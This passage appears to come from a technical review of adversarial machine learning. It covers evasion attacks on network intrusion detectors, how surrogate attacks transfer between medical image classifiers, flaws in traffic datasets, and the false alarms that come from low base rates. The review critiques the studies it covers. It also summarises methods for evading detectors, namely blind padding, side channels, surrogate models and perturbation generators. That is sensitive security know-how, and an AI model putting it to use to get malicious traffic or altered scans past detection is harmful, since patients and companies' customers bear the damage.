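elShehaby and Matrawy argue that attacks like these remain far from practical, and that research on unrealistic attacks leads to expensive defences that working detectors may not need. They set out their reasons in an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it on branches below. Some conditions are alternatives, while others must all hold together.

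Some attackers edit features. To do this, they need access to the feature list, which outsiders don't have, and they need to know which features they can change and how the current model works. They could learn about the model from an insider, by querying it, or by watching for indirect signs of its behaviour.

Attackers in the other branch change packets, which are much easier to reach than features. They must keep the packets valid, keep the attack harmful and deal with features that change as a side effect. They must also work out which packets will produce the features they want, so they need most of the same knowledge as attackers who edit features.

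elShehaby and Matrawy mark many conditions on the tree as doubtful, but these marks are their own judgements, not measured probabilities. Some conditions also depend on the situation, since a few kinds of detector do give an intruder feedback, as described earlier. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker who controls the detector wouldn't need gradients and could simply try changes until one worked. That is a good argument against elaborate mathematics but a weak one against evasion, since trial and error can evade a detector too. PLAA is an automated form of it.

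They also reviewed evasion attacks published from 2022 to 2026 and found three approaches that they consider at least partly practical:

- Blind changes need no knowledge or feedback. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added random padding to packets from infected machines. But the attacker can't tell whether the padding helps, and it can make the traffic easier to detect.
- Side channels replace direct answers from the detector. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) inferred its behaviour from signs such as response times, processor load and dropped packets. These signs also vary with how busy the network is, and collecting them takes time, during which someone may notice the intruder.
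- Surrogate models avoid queries altogether. Debicha and colleagues (2023) trained surrogates on traffic that infected machines could observe. In the experiment, however, the attacker had half of the target's training data, far more than such machines would be likely to collect.

elShehaby and Matrawy are inconsistent about whether these attacks still do harm. They repeat a 2023 survey's complaint that existing attacks on packets lack tests of whether the altered traffic remains malicious. Yet their own summary credits all three approaches with preserving the attack.

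Debicha and colleagues (2026) describe a way for an attacker to train a surrogate without the defender's data. The attacker builds a network of similar devices, records its traffic and trains the surrogate on it. They report that this attack evades detectors. Its success would depend on how closely the attacker's network resembles the real one, which an attacker can only approximate from public information.

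### Retraining the detector every day

elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether frequent retraining is another obstacle to attacks. Networks change, so a company may retrain its detector often, and an attack made for one day's model may fail on the next day's. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset divided by day, and retrained three detectors daily on a random sample of all the data so far. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples. They computed gradients for FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, and PGD on one day's model, then used the same gradients to attack that model and its next two versions. The table shows accuracy under PGD.

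| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Overall accuracy recovered strongly in every case, but the fully connected network still missed some malicious flows. It caught all of them before the attack, 50.1% under attack on the same day, 89.6% after one round of retraining and 86.1% after two. An intruder with two-day-old knowledge would still get about one malicious flow in seven past it.

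The convolutional network's figures overstate the original danger. The researchers altered benign flows as well as malicious ones, and most of the fall to 58.4% came from false alarms. The network still caught 92% of the malicious flows on the day of the attack. An intruder who wants to stay hidden controls only the malicious traffic and has no reason to make benign traffic look suspicious.

The linear model went from missing every malicious flow to catching all of them after one round of retraining. This is surprising, because two linear models trained on overlapping data often have similar weights, and a change that fools one tends to fool the other. The new day's traffic may have changed the weights a great deal, which could be checked by comparing the weights before and after retraining.

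The attacker in the experiment also had no chance to prepare for retraining. An attacker could make examples that fool several versions of a model at once, or use larger changes so that the examples are more likely to work after retraining. elShehaby and Matrawy note that blind changes would probably work as well after retraining as before, because they don't rely on gradients. They consider blind changes the most practical attack, so this limits the protection retraining offers.

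### What each side has tested

The two sides mostly test different premises. You et al. showed that plausible changes to packets can produce features that fool six detectors when the attacker gets plenty of feedback. elShehaby and Matrawy showed that attacks do much less damage when the attacker's knowledge of the model is out of date. They tested this with feature edits that no outsider could make directly.

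| Premise | Evidence for or against it |
|---|---|
| Changes to packets can fool a detector | You and colleagues found this in simulation on three datasets |
| An intruder can get the detector's answers | You and colleagues assume it, and elShehaby and Matrawy argue against it. Neither team tested it on a working network |
| A surrogate can replace those answers | Debicha and colleagues report success with a separate dataset |
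| The altered attack still does harm | You and colleagues checked written rules and the size of the changes, not a live attack |
| Knowledge of the model stays useful after retraining | elShehaby and Matrawy found that it quickly loses most of its value, for gradient attacks on features |

PLAA's mean of 92.78% therefore does not estimate how often an intruder would succeed against a company. The retraining experiment does not show that an intruder would fail either, because it did not include changes to packets or attackers who plan for retraining. A more direct test would put a regularly retrained detector in front of a test server, hide the detector's alerts from the attackers, and count only the altered attacks that both evade detection and achieve their purpose.

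Attacks based on timing are closer to what an outsider can do. The attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, described earlier, worked on fewer kinds of traffic than PLAA but requires fewer assumptions about what the receiving program will accept.

### Datasets that make detection too easy

All these experiments rely on recorded or artificial traffic, and some of the datasets have serious flaws. Nassiri and colleagues found that 722,725 of the 1,772,641 rows they loaded from N-BaIoT, or about 41%, were exact duplicates. Splitting such data at random can put copies of the same row in both the training set and the test set, so a model can classify some test rows correctly by memorizing their copies. With an 80/20 split, a test row with one duplicate has about an 80% chance of having that duplicate in the training set.

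Nassiri and colleagues also checked how well a threshold on a single feature could separate benign traffic from attacks. In N-BaIoT, a threshold on one measure of packet timing was right 98.9% of the time. In CIC-IDS2017, seven features, all related to packet length, each exceeded 97%. A detector trained on such data may learn little beyond these features. Evasion could then look easy in a study that allows changes to the dominant feature, while the detector could look robust in a study that forbids them. Nassiri and colleagues removed the duplicates and these eight features before their own tests, but the models still classified almost every ordinary row correctly.

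Some features reveal how researchers built a dataset. Every packet carries a "time to live" (TTL), a counter that the sending computer typically sets to 64 or 128 and each router reduces by one. In UNSW-NB15, different machines produced the benign and malicious traffic, so a model can classify traffic by using the TTL to recognize the machine instead of examining its behavior.

Atif and Ali removed suspicious features in three stages. At each stage they trained XGBoost on UNSW-NB15, then tested it on that dataset and on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which comes from a different network.

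| Features removed | F1 on the same network | Attacks missed on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.997 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 98.5% |
| These and three more, on TCP flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 12.9% |

All three versions had nearly perfect scores on the original network, although two of them missed almost every attack on the other network. Even the third version wrongly flagged 27.5% of the other network's benign flows. RoBERTa, given the same features, caught as many attacks as XGBoost but wrongly flagged 77.6% of benign flows.

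This comparison favours XGBoost because Atif and Ali chose the final features by XGBoost's score on the second network and then compared the two models on that same network. Choosing the features on a third network would have been fairer.

In the opposite direction, both detectors failed, even though no one had altered the traffic to evade them. After training on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, XGBoost caught 3.9% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15 and RoBERTa caught 3.2%. Atif and Ali suggest that the first dataset contains mostly floods and password guessing, which may teach a model to look for large volumes of traffic, while many attacks in the second are quieter. Results for each type of attack would test this explanation, but they didn't record them.

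## Which attacks transfer between models, datasets and fields

Atif and Ali's detectors failed on another network's traffic even though nobody had attacked them. Deliberate attacks can also carry over from one model or dataset to another, and this matters most to attackers who can't inspect their target. Researchers use "transfer" for several different things:

- An altered input made for one model also fools a second model trained on the same data.
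- An altered input also fools a model trained on different data.
- A program that learned to alter one kind of image, such as paintings, also works on another kind, such as photographs.
- An attack method works on a new kind of data after someone adapts it, as when researchers use a text attack on DNA.

Attacks can transfer between models, datasets or fields, and evidence of one kind of transfer is often weak evidence of another. For example, a text attack may work well on DNA models even if none of the sequences it alters to fool one model also fool a second.

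### Attacking medical classifiers through a surrogate

The main earlier study of transfer between medical classifiers is by Bortsova and colleagues. Their attacker can't query the target or see its parameters, so it computes every perturbation on a surrogate. They tested attacks in three specialities, using 88,702 fundus photographs to detect referable diabetic retinopathy, 112,120 chest X-rays to detect 14 conditions, and 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue to detect breast cancer that had spread. The classifiers used two convolutional network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD, and most results are averages over both attacks and both designs.

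The main experiments used a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

The results are AUC (also called AUROC) values, which measure how reliably a classifier scores diseased images above healthy ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so an attack that lowers it from 0.86 to 0.44 makes the classifier useless, although the paper also describes this as keeping 51% of the original performance.

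The attack altered both diseased and healthy images, which lowers the AUC more than altering only one group would. Suppose a diseased image scores 0.7 and a healthy one 0.4, and the attack can move each score by 0.2. Altering both gives 0.5 and 0.6, so the healthy image ranks higher. Altering only the healthy image gives 0.7 and 0.6, and the order stays correct. A doctor who wants payment for unnecessary treatment would alter only healthy images, so the drop in AUC can overstate the damage from that kind of fraud.

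### Shared pre-training

Many medical classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while others start from random parameters. Bortsova and colleagues compared the two, training the target and surrogate on the same medical images. The table shows the target's AUC.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
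| No attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, both random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, only target pre-trained | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Same design, only surrogate pre-trained | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Different designs, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different designs, both random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal images, the attack transferred almost perfectly between two pre-trained networks of the same design. Finlayson and colleagues' earlier surrogate attack on retinopathy images was similarly effective, and both of their networks were also pre-trained on ImageNet.

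Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-training gives two networks similar boundaries between classes, so an image that crosses one boundary tends to cross the other. Networks of the same design have identical parameters at the start if they use the same pre-trained version. Identical starting parameters can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training also increased transfer between different designs on retinal images and X-rays. The networks may also keep some features they learned from photographs.

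The X-ray results suggest that transfer depends on more than the similarity between surrogate and target. When the surrogate had a different design and started from random weights, the attack lowered a pre-trained target's AUC from 0.78 to 0.59. It lowered the AUC of a target that also started from random weights only from 0.75 to 0.64, even though that target had more in common with the surrogate. Pre-training may have made the X-ray classifier easier to fool in general, but on retinal images a pre-trained target kept an AUC of 0.86 against the same kind of surrogate.

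Lymph node images showed the reverse, with attacks transferring more between randomly initialized networks. Bortsova and colleagues link this to how much pre-training helped on unaltered images. Pre-training raised the AUC by 0.08 on retinal images and 0.03 on X-rays but didn't help on lymph node images, and its effect on transfer followed the same order. This link is plausible but rests on only three tasks.

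The pattern also didn't hold when they trained the targets on a tenth as many images. On lymph node images, pre-training then lowered the AUC without an attack from 0.81 to 0.79. If the pattern had held, the pre-trained targets should have been harder to fool, but the attack lowered their AUC to 0.73 and that of the randomly initialized targets only to 0.78. These differences are small, so the reversal on lymph node images may depend on the amount of training data.

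### Training on different patients

An attacker who can download the target's training images can train a surrogate closer to the target than one who can't. To measure the difference, Bortsova and colleagues split each collection into two halves with no patients in common. They trained the target on the first half and each surrogate on the first half, the second half, or a random 50% of the second half. All the networks started from random parameters.

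| Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same design, part of other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, part of other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

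When the surrogate and target had the same design, training the surrogate on different patients from the target weakened the attack in all three specialities. On retinal images, this weakened the attack about as much as using a different design did. On X-rays and lymph node images, using a different design weakened it more, and also training on different patients then had little further effect.

Both halves came from the same collection, so their cameras, image quality and labels were similar. A hospital's private images would probably differ more from a public dataset, which could weaken the attack further, but the experiment didn't test this.

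The experiment with small training sets is closer to the situation of a hospital with few images of its own. The retinal target networks were trained on about 3,900 photographs, and the surrogates on about ten times as many, taken from other patients. When both networks were pre-trained and had the same design, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13, so a small private dataset gave little protection to a network that started from a public model.

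The AUC of randomly initialized retinal targets hardly changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but they were poor classifiers to begin with. The lymph node results are better evidence that private data can help, because a randomly initialized classifier with a useful AUC of 0.81 fell only to 0.78.

Inception-v3 tended to be more vulnerable than DenseNet-121 on X-rays, but slightly less vulnerable on lymph node images. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Su and colleagues of 18 ImageNet classifiers, which suggested that attacks transfer only within a family of similar designs. The retinal results don't fit this, because an attack between the two different designs cut the AUC to 0.24 when both networks were pre-trained.

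### The same budget in different kinds of image

A perturbation that is invisible in one kind of image may be noticeable in another. The paper reports its first authors' side-by-side comparison of a sample of altered images with the originals. At a budget of 0.02, the change was subtle but visible in the X-rays and almost invisible in the retinal and lymph node images. The main experiments used 0.02 because it was the largest budget that still looked subtle in all three.

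They also computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns in two images, but nobody has established what value would mean a change is invisible. The paper acknowledges that a better test would have used medical experts who didn't know which images were altered.

As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled each perturbation's pixel changes across the image. At a budget of 0.02, the shuffled changes lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so the real attacks worked because of how their pixel changes were arranged. At larger budgets, general image degradation caused part of the damage. For example, shuffled FGSM changes at a budget of 0.06 lowered the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.73.

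Bortsova and colleagues attacked a pre-trained retinal classifier through a surrogate and reduced its AUC to 0.00 with an almost invisible change. They argue that medical classifiers may not be very easy to attack this way, because in their earlier tests of different perturbation budgets, the changes became visible before the attacks were highly effective. But those tests used only randomly initialized networks, so the argument doesn't apply to pre-trained ones, which are common.

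### A larger study without medical training

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested many more combinations, with seven models, seven attacks, five budgets and four medical image datasets. They count an attack as successful when the target model mislabels the altered image. They report success rates of 91.1% to 93.4% for transfer between vision transformers and about 72% to 82% for transfer between convolutional networks.

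These rates are weak evidence about diagnostic classifiers because Curl and colleagues trained none of the models on the medical tasks. They used models trained on ImageNet without any retraining. A network trained to recognize dogs and cars can't be expected to tell one type of tissue from another. If it guessed at random among the nine classes in one of the datasets, it would be wrong about 89% of the time without an attack, and all those errors would count as successes under this definition. Curl and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy on unaltered images, so the attacks' own effect is unknown.

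The success rates also barely changed when the perturbation budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. The rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for transfer between convolutional networks, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transfer between transformers. Curl and colleagues conclude that the size of a perturbation doesn't reliably predict its success. A simpler explanation is that the models already misclassified many of the images before the attack. The attacks must still have changed some answers, because they succeeded more often on the models the researchers computed them for.

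One attack combined gradients from several models and reached 92.3% in the transfer tests, compared with about 81% for each of the others. Curl and colleagues say it combined all the surrogates in a family, and the same models also served as targets. If they didn't leave out the target each time, the attack used the target's own gradients and wasn't a test of transfer.

Curl and colleagues tested transfer only from one convolutional network to another and from one transformer to another. Bortsova and colleagues used only convolutional networks. Neither study shows whether an attack made on a convolutional network would fool a transformer trained to make the same diagnosis.

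### From one traffic dataset to another

For network data, Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021) distinguished transfer between datasets from transfer between models in *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*. They tried five attacks on two convolutional networks, with 9 and 15 convolutional layers, trained on three datasets: N-BaIoT's household-device traffic, a collection of legitimate and malicious domain names, and RIPE Atlas's internet measurements.

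Attacks almost never transferred between networks trained on different datasets, even when the networks had the same design. They sometimes transferred very well between the two designs when both were trained on the same data. JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential values, succeeded at least 99.6% of the time in some tests on N-BaIoT. On domain names, attacks made on the deeper network with an iterated form of FGSM succeeded every time against the other network, but the researchers list no successful transfer in the other direction. They found no transfer with RIPE Atlas.

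The failures of attacks to transfer between datasets are less informative than they seem, because the datasets describe different things. A network trained on domain names has no basis for judging traffic from a security camera, so its response to an altered record of that traffic is hard to interpret. Two companies' intrusion detectors would have much more in common.

Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*, used two more closely related traffic datasets, CIC and UNSW. Standard attacks often stop as soon as the source model misclassifies the input, which leaves the altered input close to the boundary between classes. A second model with a slightly different boundary may still label it correctly. Their attack therefore pushes the input further past the source model's boundary, up to a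 limit on the total change.

With this method, success rates ranged from 43% to 100% between networks of the same design trained on different datasets. The researchers count a rate above 40% as successful transfer, while the 2021 study required more than 50%. The lower threshold is a weak test when there are only two labels, because a detector that guessed at random would be wrong half the time.

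There are several reasons to doubt these results:

- Attacks seemed to work better when more things differed. With the deeper network as the source, success rates were between 41% and 92% when the two designs had the same training data, but between 53% and 100% when the data differed too. The targets may already have been wrong about unaltered traffic from the other dataset, as Atif and Ali's detectors often were. The reported accuracies, of 97% or more, are for each network's own dataset.
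- For the deeper design, the FGSM results for UNSW to CIC are identical to those for CIC to UNSW, down to the last printed digit. This suggests a copying error.
- As printed, the algorithm checks the target's answer while it searches, which an attacker facing an unknown detector couldn't do. The check may not matter much, because the search also stops once it fools the source model.

The 2023 study attributes its higher rates to stronger attacks, but it also used different datasets. Running the standard attacks on those datasets would show how much the stronger attacks raised the rates.

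The two studies suggest that attacks can transfer between different neural networks trained on the same traffic data, but it remains unclear how well they transfer between datasets. The tests used altered model inputs, not live traffic. The surrogate attack on tabular foundation models, described earlier, has the same limitation.

### Generators trained on paintings or X-rays

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every image. A perturbation generator is a network that learns how to alter images in general and can then alter a new one in a single pass. Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether a generator trained on one kind of image would work on another. They trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, among other images. Training works as follows:

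1. The generator alters a training image.
2. The software limits the change to the perturbation budget.
3. A classifier with fixed parameters scores the original and the altered image.
4. The training procedure adjusts the generator so that the altered image scores much lower than the original for the original label.

The generator learns to increase the loss

CE(D(x′) − D(x), y),

where D(x) and D(x′) are the classifier's scores for the original and altered image, y is the original label, and CE is cross-entropy. A simpler loss, CE(D(x′), y), ignores the scores for the original. In one comparison, the new loss raised the fooling rate on a DenseNet from 66.5% to 75.2%. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the first label was correct.

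The paper's abstract mentions paintings, cartoons and medical images and reports success rates of up to about 99%. The results near 99% come from generators that were trained on pictures from another field, but against ImageNet classifiers, and then tested on other ImageNet classifiers. Success also depended on the target classifier. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 99.0% of images but ResNet-152 on only 47.9%.

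In a harder test, Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on chest X-rays against CheXNet, a pneumonia classifier, then used the generator to alter everyday photographs. The table compares the generator's fooling rates with those of random noise at two perturbation limits, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Target | Noise, ε = 10 | X-ray generator, ε = 10 | Noise, ε = 32 | X-ray generator, ε = 32 |
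|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 23.6% | 40.8% | 61.1% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 47.2% | 62.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.1% | 20.5% | 39.9% | 59.5% |

VGG-19 was the only target on which the generator clearly beat noise at the smaller budget. At the larger budget, it beat noise on all three targets, but each pixel could change by an eighth of the full range, and noise alone changed many labels. The DenseNet-121 target was the hardest to fool, even though CheXNet is also a DenseNet-121. A shared architecture therefore didn't help the attack transfer here, unlike in the experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, where both networks had learned the same medical task.

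The targets in these tests all classify everyday images, so the study doesn't show that a generator trained on paintings would fool a medical classifier. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) tested medical classifiers adapted from networks trained on natural images. It used natural images to compute universal perturbations, which are single patterns that can be added to many images, and these patterns fooled the classifiers. An attacker may therefore not need private medical images, but still needs a model from which to compute the pattern.

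Newer generators transfer better, at least between kinds of photograph. *NAT* (2025) tested attacks on classifiers for three specialized sets of photographs, including birds and aircraft but again no medical images. Average accuracy was 90.8% before the attack, 70.7% under the 2019 method of Naseer and colleagues, and 40.9% under the new one. With 10 queries for each image instead of one, the new attack reduced accuracy to 18.0%. The 70.7% figure suggests that the 2019 method's 99% success rate doesn't carry over even to other photographs.

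### Moving a method to a new kind of data

Researchers can also adapt an attack method to a field it wasn't designed for. BERT-Attack, adapted from film reviews to DNA, had an average success rate of 99.0% in GenoArmory. PGD, adapted from images to network flow records, fooled several detectors. In both cases the search method carried over easily, but the original way of keeping the true label unchanged did not.

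| | Text attack on DNA | Gradient attack on flow records |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over | Finding influential tokens and replacing them | Moving each value in the direction that raises the loss |
| What no longer works | Choosing replacements with a similar meaning | Using one small budget for every value |
| What can go wrong | The DNA loses its function | No real traffic has the altered values |
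| How to check | Measure the DNA's function in a laboratory | Build the traffic and test it on a machine |

BERT-Attack often succeeds in changing a DNA model's answer, but the altered sequences may not be adversarial examples, because replacing a token can change what the DNA does.

The first difficulty for gradient attacks is setting the budget, which limits how much an attack may change the input. Itzhakev and colleagues point out that the usual measures of size make sense only when all the features are numbers on a common scale. Rescaling the features solves only part of the problem. Suppose a flow's duration has a standard deviation of 100 seconds, its packet count has a standard deviation of 5, and the budget is 0.1 standard deviations. The attack may then change the duration by up to 10 seconds and the packet count by up to half a packet. An attacker can easily wait 10 seconds but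 can't send half a packet. Counting how many features changed avoids the scale problem but ignores how much each one changed.

Itzhakev and colleagues propose a way to keep related features consistent. Some features can be calculated with a known formula, as body mass index can from height and weight. For others, they train a regression model to predict the feature from those that influence it, and put the prediction in the altered record. Regression gives plausible values when a relation is approximate, but it suits mean packet size less well, because that relation is exact and a close prediction would still be wrong. Their tests used data on social media users, intensive care patients and video quality, so applying the method to network traffic would be another adaptation.

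### No common test across the three fields

A brief search found no study that tested medical images, biological data and network traffic under one protocol. The published success rates don't show which field's classifiers are easier to fool, because they measure different things. GenoArmory reports the relative loss of accuracy, You and colleagues report the share of detected malicious flows that later passed as benign, and Bortsova and colleagues report how well a classifier still ranks images.

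A fair comparison would give the attacker equivalent knowledge in each field, such as the target's design but not its training data. It would count only inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack, and would test random changes of the same size as the attack's for comparison. Someone would also have to check whether a sample of the altered inputs had kept their true labels.

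## What a wrong classification costs

An attack's success rate counts every wrong label equally, regardless of how it affects the patient, network or DNA order. The table compares typical errors by their consequences and by whether a person reviews the result.

| Error | Who bears the harm | When someone notices | Can anyone undo it? | Does a person review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | The patient | At the next scan, or when symptoms appear | Often only in part | Only if a doctor also reads the scan |
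| False finding of cancer | The patient and whoever pays | Usually after further tests | Not if surgery has taken place | Usually, before treatment |
| Missed intrusion | The company and its customers | The same day, months later or never | Staff can rebuild machines but can't recover stolen secrets | Rarely |
| False intrusion alert | The security staff | When someone investigates | Yes, except for the lost time | Yes, if staff get to it |
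| Missed hazardous DNA order | Possibly the public | Perhaps never | Not reliably, once the DNA has shipped | Only if another check raises a concern |
| Legitimate DNA order flagged | The customer | Within days | Yes, after a delay | Yes |
| Wrong research label | The research team | When an experiment contradicts it | Usually | Only if someone tests the prediction |

### Why missed cases get less scrutiny

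In all three fields, a positive result usually leads to another check. A doctor orders a biopsy before treating a suspected tumour, and an employee reviews a flagged DNA order. Negative results usually get no second check, because few people have a reason to reopen a scan, connection or order that the classifier passed. An attacker who wants something harmful to look harmless therefore benefits from this lack of review as well as from the classifier's mistake. Billing fraud needs the opposite error, a false finding of disease, but the usual check may fail there too, because the doctor who would order the second test is committing the fraud.

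Most imaging software advises a doctor who also looks at the image, but some products are used without one. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the photograph. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Those with a negative result return for another test in a year, and missed disease can do permanent damage in that time. In Europe, ChestLink was certified in 2022 to report, without a radiologist, chest X-rays that it classifies as normal, so no radiologist would catch an abnormality it missed.

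The harm from a missed DNA order is much harder to estimate. It depends on whether the DNA works as intended and whether the customer has the skill and intention to misuse it. If so, the harm could reach people with no connection to the order. A false flag typically delays a laboratory by a few days. This difference justifies many false flags for each dangerous order stopped, though reviewers' time limits the number.

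A wrong label in research often does the least harm, because researchers tend to test a promising prediction before relying on it. If a classifier wrongly labels a sequence "promoter", the experiment fails and the team loses some weeks. If it labels a real promoter "not promoter", the team may never test that sequence, and the mistake could stay in a database for years. Errors matter more when a research model moves into a clinic, where a false "harmful" label for a mutation in the cancer-linked gene BRCA1 could contribute to a decision to have preventive surgery.

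### Rare events and false alarms

How many false alarms a classifier raises for each real case depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition or event is among the cases examined. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to this problem. The chance that an alert is real is

P(attack | alert) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

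where p is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of attacks that raise an alert) and f is the false alarm rate (the share of harmless events that do).

His introductory example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people with a disease and for people without it. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill but also gives a positive result to 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy.

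Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only 66% of alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at 1 in 1,000. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the lower false alarm rate. He concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness.

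Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010), an influential critique of machine learning for intrusion detection, compares this task with product recommendation, where a bad suggestion does a shop little harm. A false intrusion alert takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage, so far fewer errors of either kind are acceptable in intrusion detection.

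### Ten million flows and a thousand patients

A company's network might carry 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious flows and flags 0.1% of the benign ones would raise 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The table shows what happens when an evasion attack halves the detection rate, and compares the network with a clinic that screens 1,000 patients, 10 of them ill. The last two rows replace the hypothetical detector with the mammogram classifier that Zhou and colleagues attacked, which found 59.5% of cancers and wrongly flagged 12.4% of normal images.

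| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 | 1.0% |
| Network, detection halved | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 0.5% |
| Clinic, same detector | 10 | 1 | 11 | 91% |
| Clinic, same detector, detection halved | 5 | 1 | 6 | 83% |
| Clinic, mammogram classifier | 6 | 123 | 129 | 5% |
| Clinic, mammogram classifier, detection halved | 3 | 123 | 126 | 2% |

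On the network, nobody watching the alert volume would notice the attack, because it reduces the number of alerts by about 0.5%. Even if benign flows set off false alerts independently of one another, the number of false alerts would typically vary by about 100 from day to day, twice the size of the drop, and real traffic varies more than that.

The number of confirmed attacks would be more informative, because it falls by half. But it would also fall if intruders made fewer attempts, and staff can confirm an attack only if they investigate the alert.

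With the same detector, the clinic's alerts drop from about 11 to 6, which someone might notice over several weeks. With the more realistic mammogram classifier, the attack is again hidden in the total number of alerts, because false alarms greatly outnumber the cancers found. In either case, a forger who alters one patient's scan would leave no sign in the totals.

Many published detectors look better than they would on a real network because researchers test them on datasets with a far higher share of attacks than real traffic has. Atif and Ali, who cite Sommer and Paxson's critique, used equal numbers of malicious and benign flows and warn against reading their precision (the share of alerts that are true) as an estimate for a working network. On their test data, XGBoost's precision was 99.4% before the evasion attack and never fell below 98.8%, even when the detector missed more than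 half of the malicious flows. Its false alarm rate was 0.57%. At that rate, on a network with 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, it would raise about 57,000 false alerts a day, and fewer than 1 alert in 500 would be true.

### How many alerts people can review

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of alerts at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Its network monitoring tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them were connected with successful attacks. If all nine members of the security team had spent eight hours only on alerts, they would have had 11 seconds for each one on a day with 24,000. Software handled some of the alerts.

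At least 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly matched a rule but the event had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program the organisation had chosen to keep. Better pattern matching wouldn't remove these alerts. DNA suppliers face a similar problem when a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus orders part of its sequence. The software identifies the DNA correctly, but the order is legitimate.

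This was a research centre with an unusually open network, so other organisations may receive far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) found no standard benchmark for alert volume. It cites reports ranging from a few hundred to more than ten thousand alerts a day, but puts the median organisation at about 100. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in a week from one of several monitoring tools at one company.

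Surveys agree that many alerts go unread but disagree on how many:

- TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey with an average of 4,330 alerts a day for seven staff, who investigated 37% of them. That would leave each person about two minutes per investigated alert.
- SANS, a security training organisation, says that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, citing its own 2025 survey.
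- Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives a figure of 28%, from a survey of 250 professionals. In the same survey, 60% said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident.

Companies that sell security products paid for the first and third surveys, so they stood to benefit from high numbers. The 60% figure also doesn't show how dangerous it is to ignore an alert, because one such incident among a million ignored alerts would be enough for a respondent to say yes.

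Ranking alerts by risk can reduce the work, though it can't reveal a malicious flow that raised no alert. Uetz and colleagues scored alerts by features such as how rare they were and how many different rules one machine had set off. Across eight datasets, a true alert outranked a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when they used only the severity level assigned by each rule's author. In the example with 10,000 false alerts, about 800 would still rank above an average true alert, instead of 2,800.

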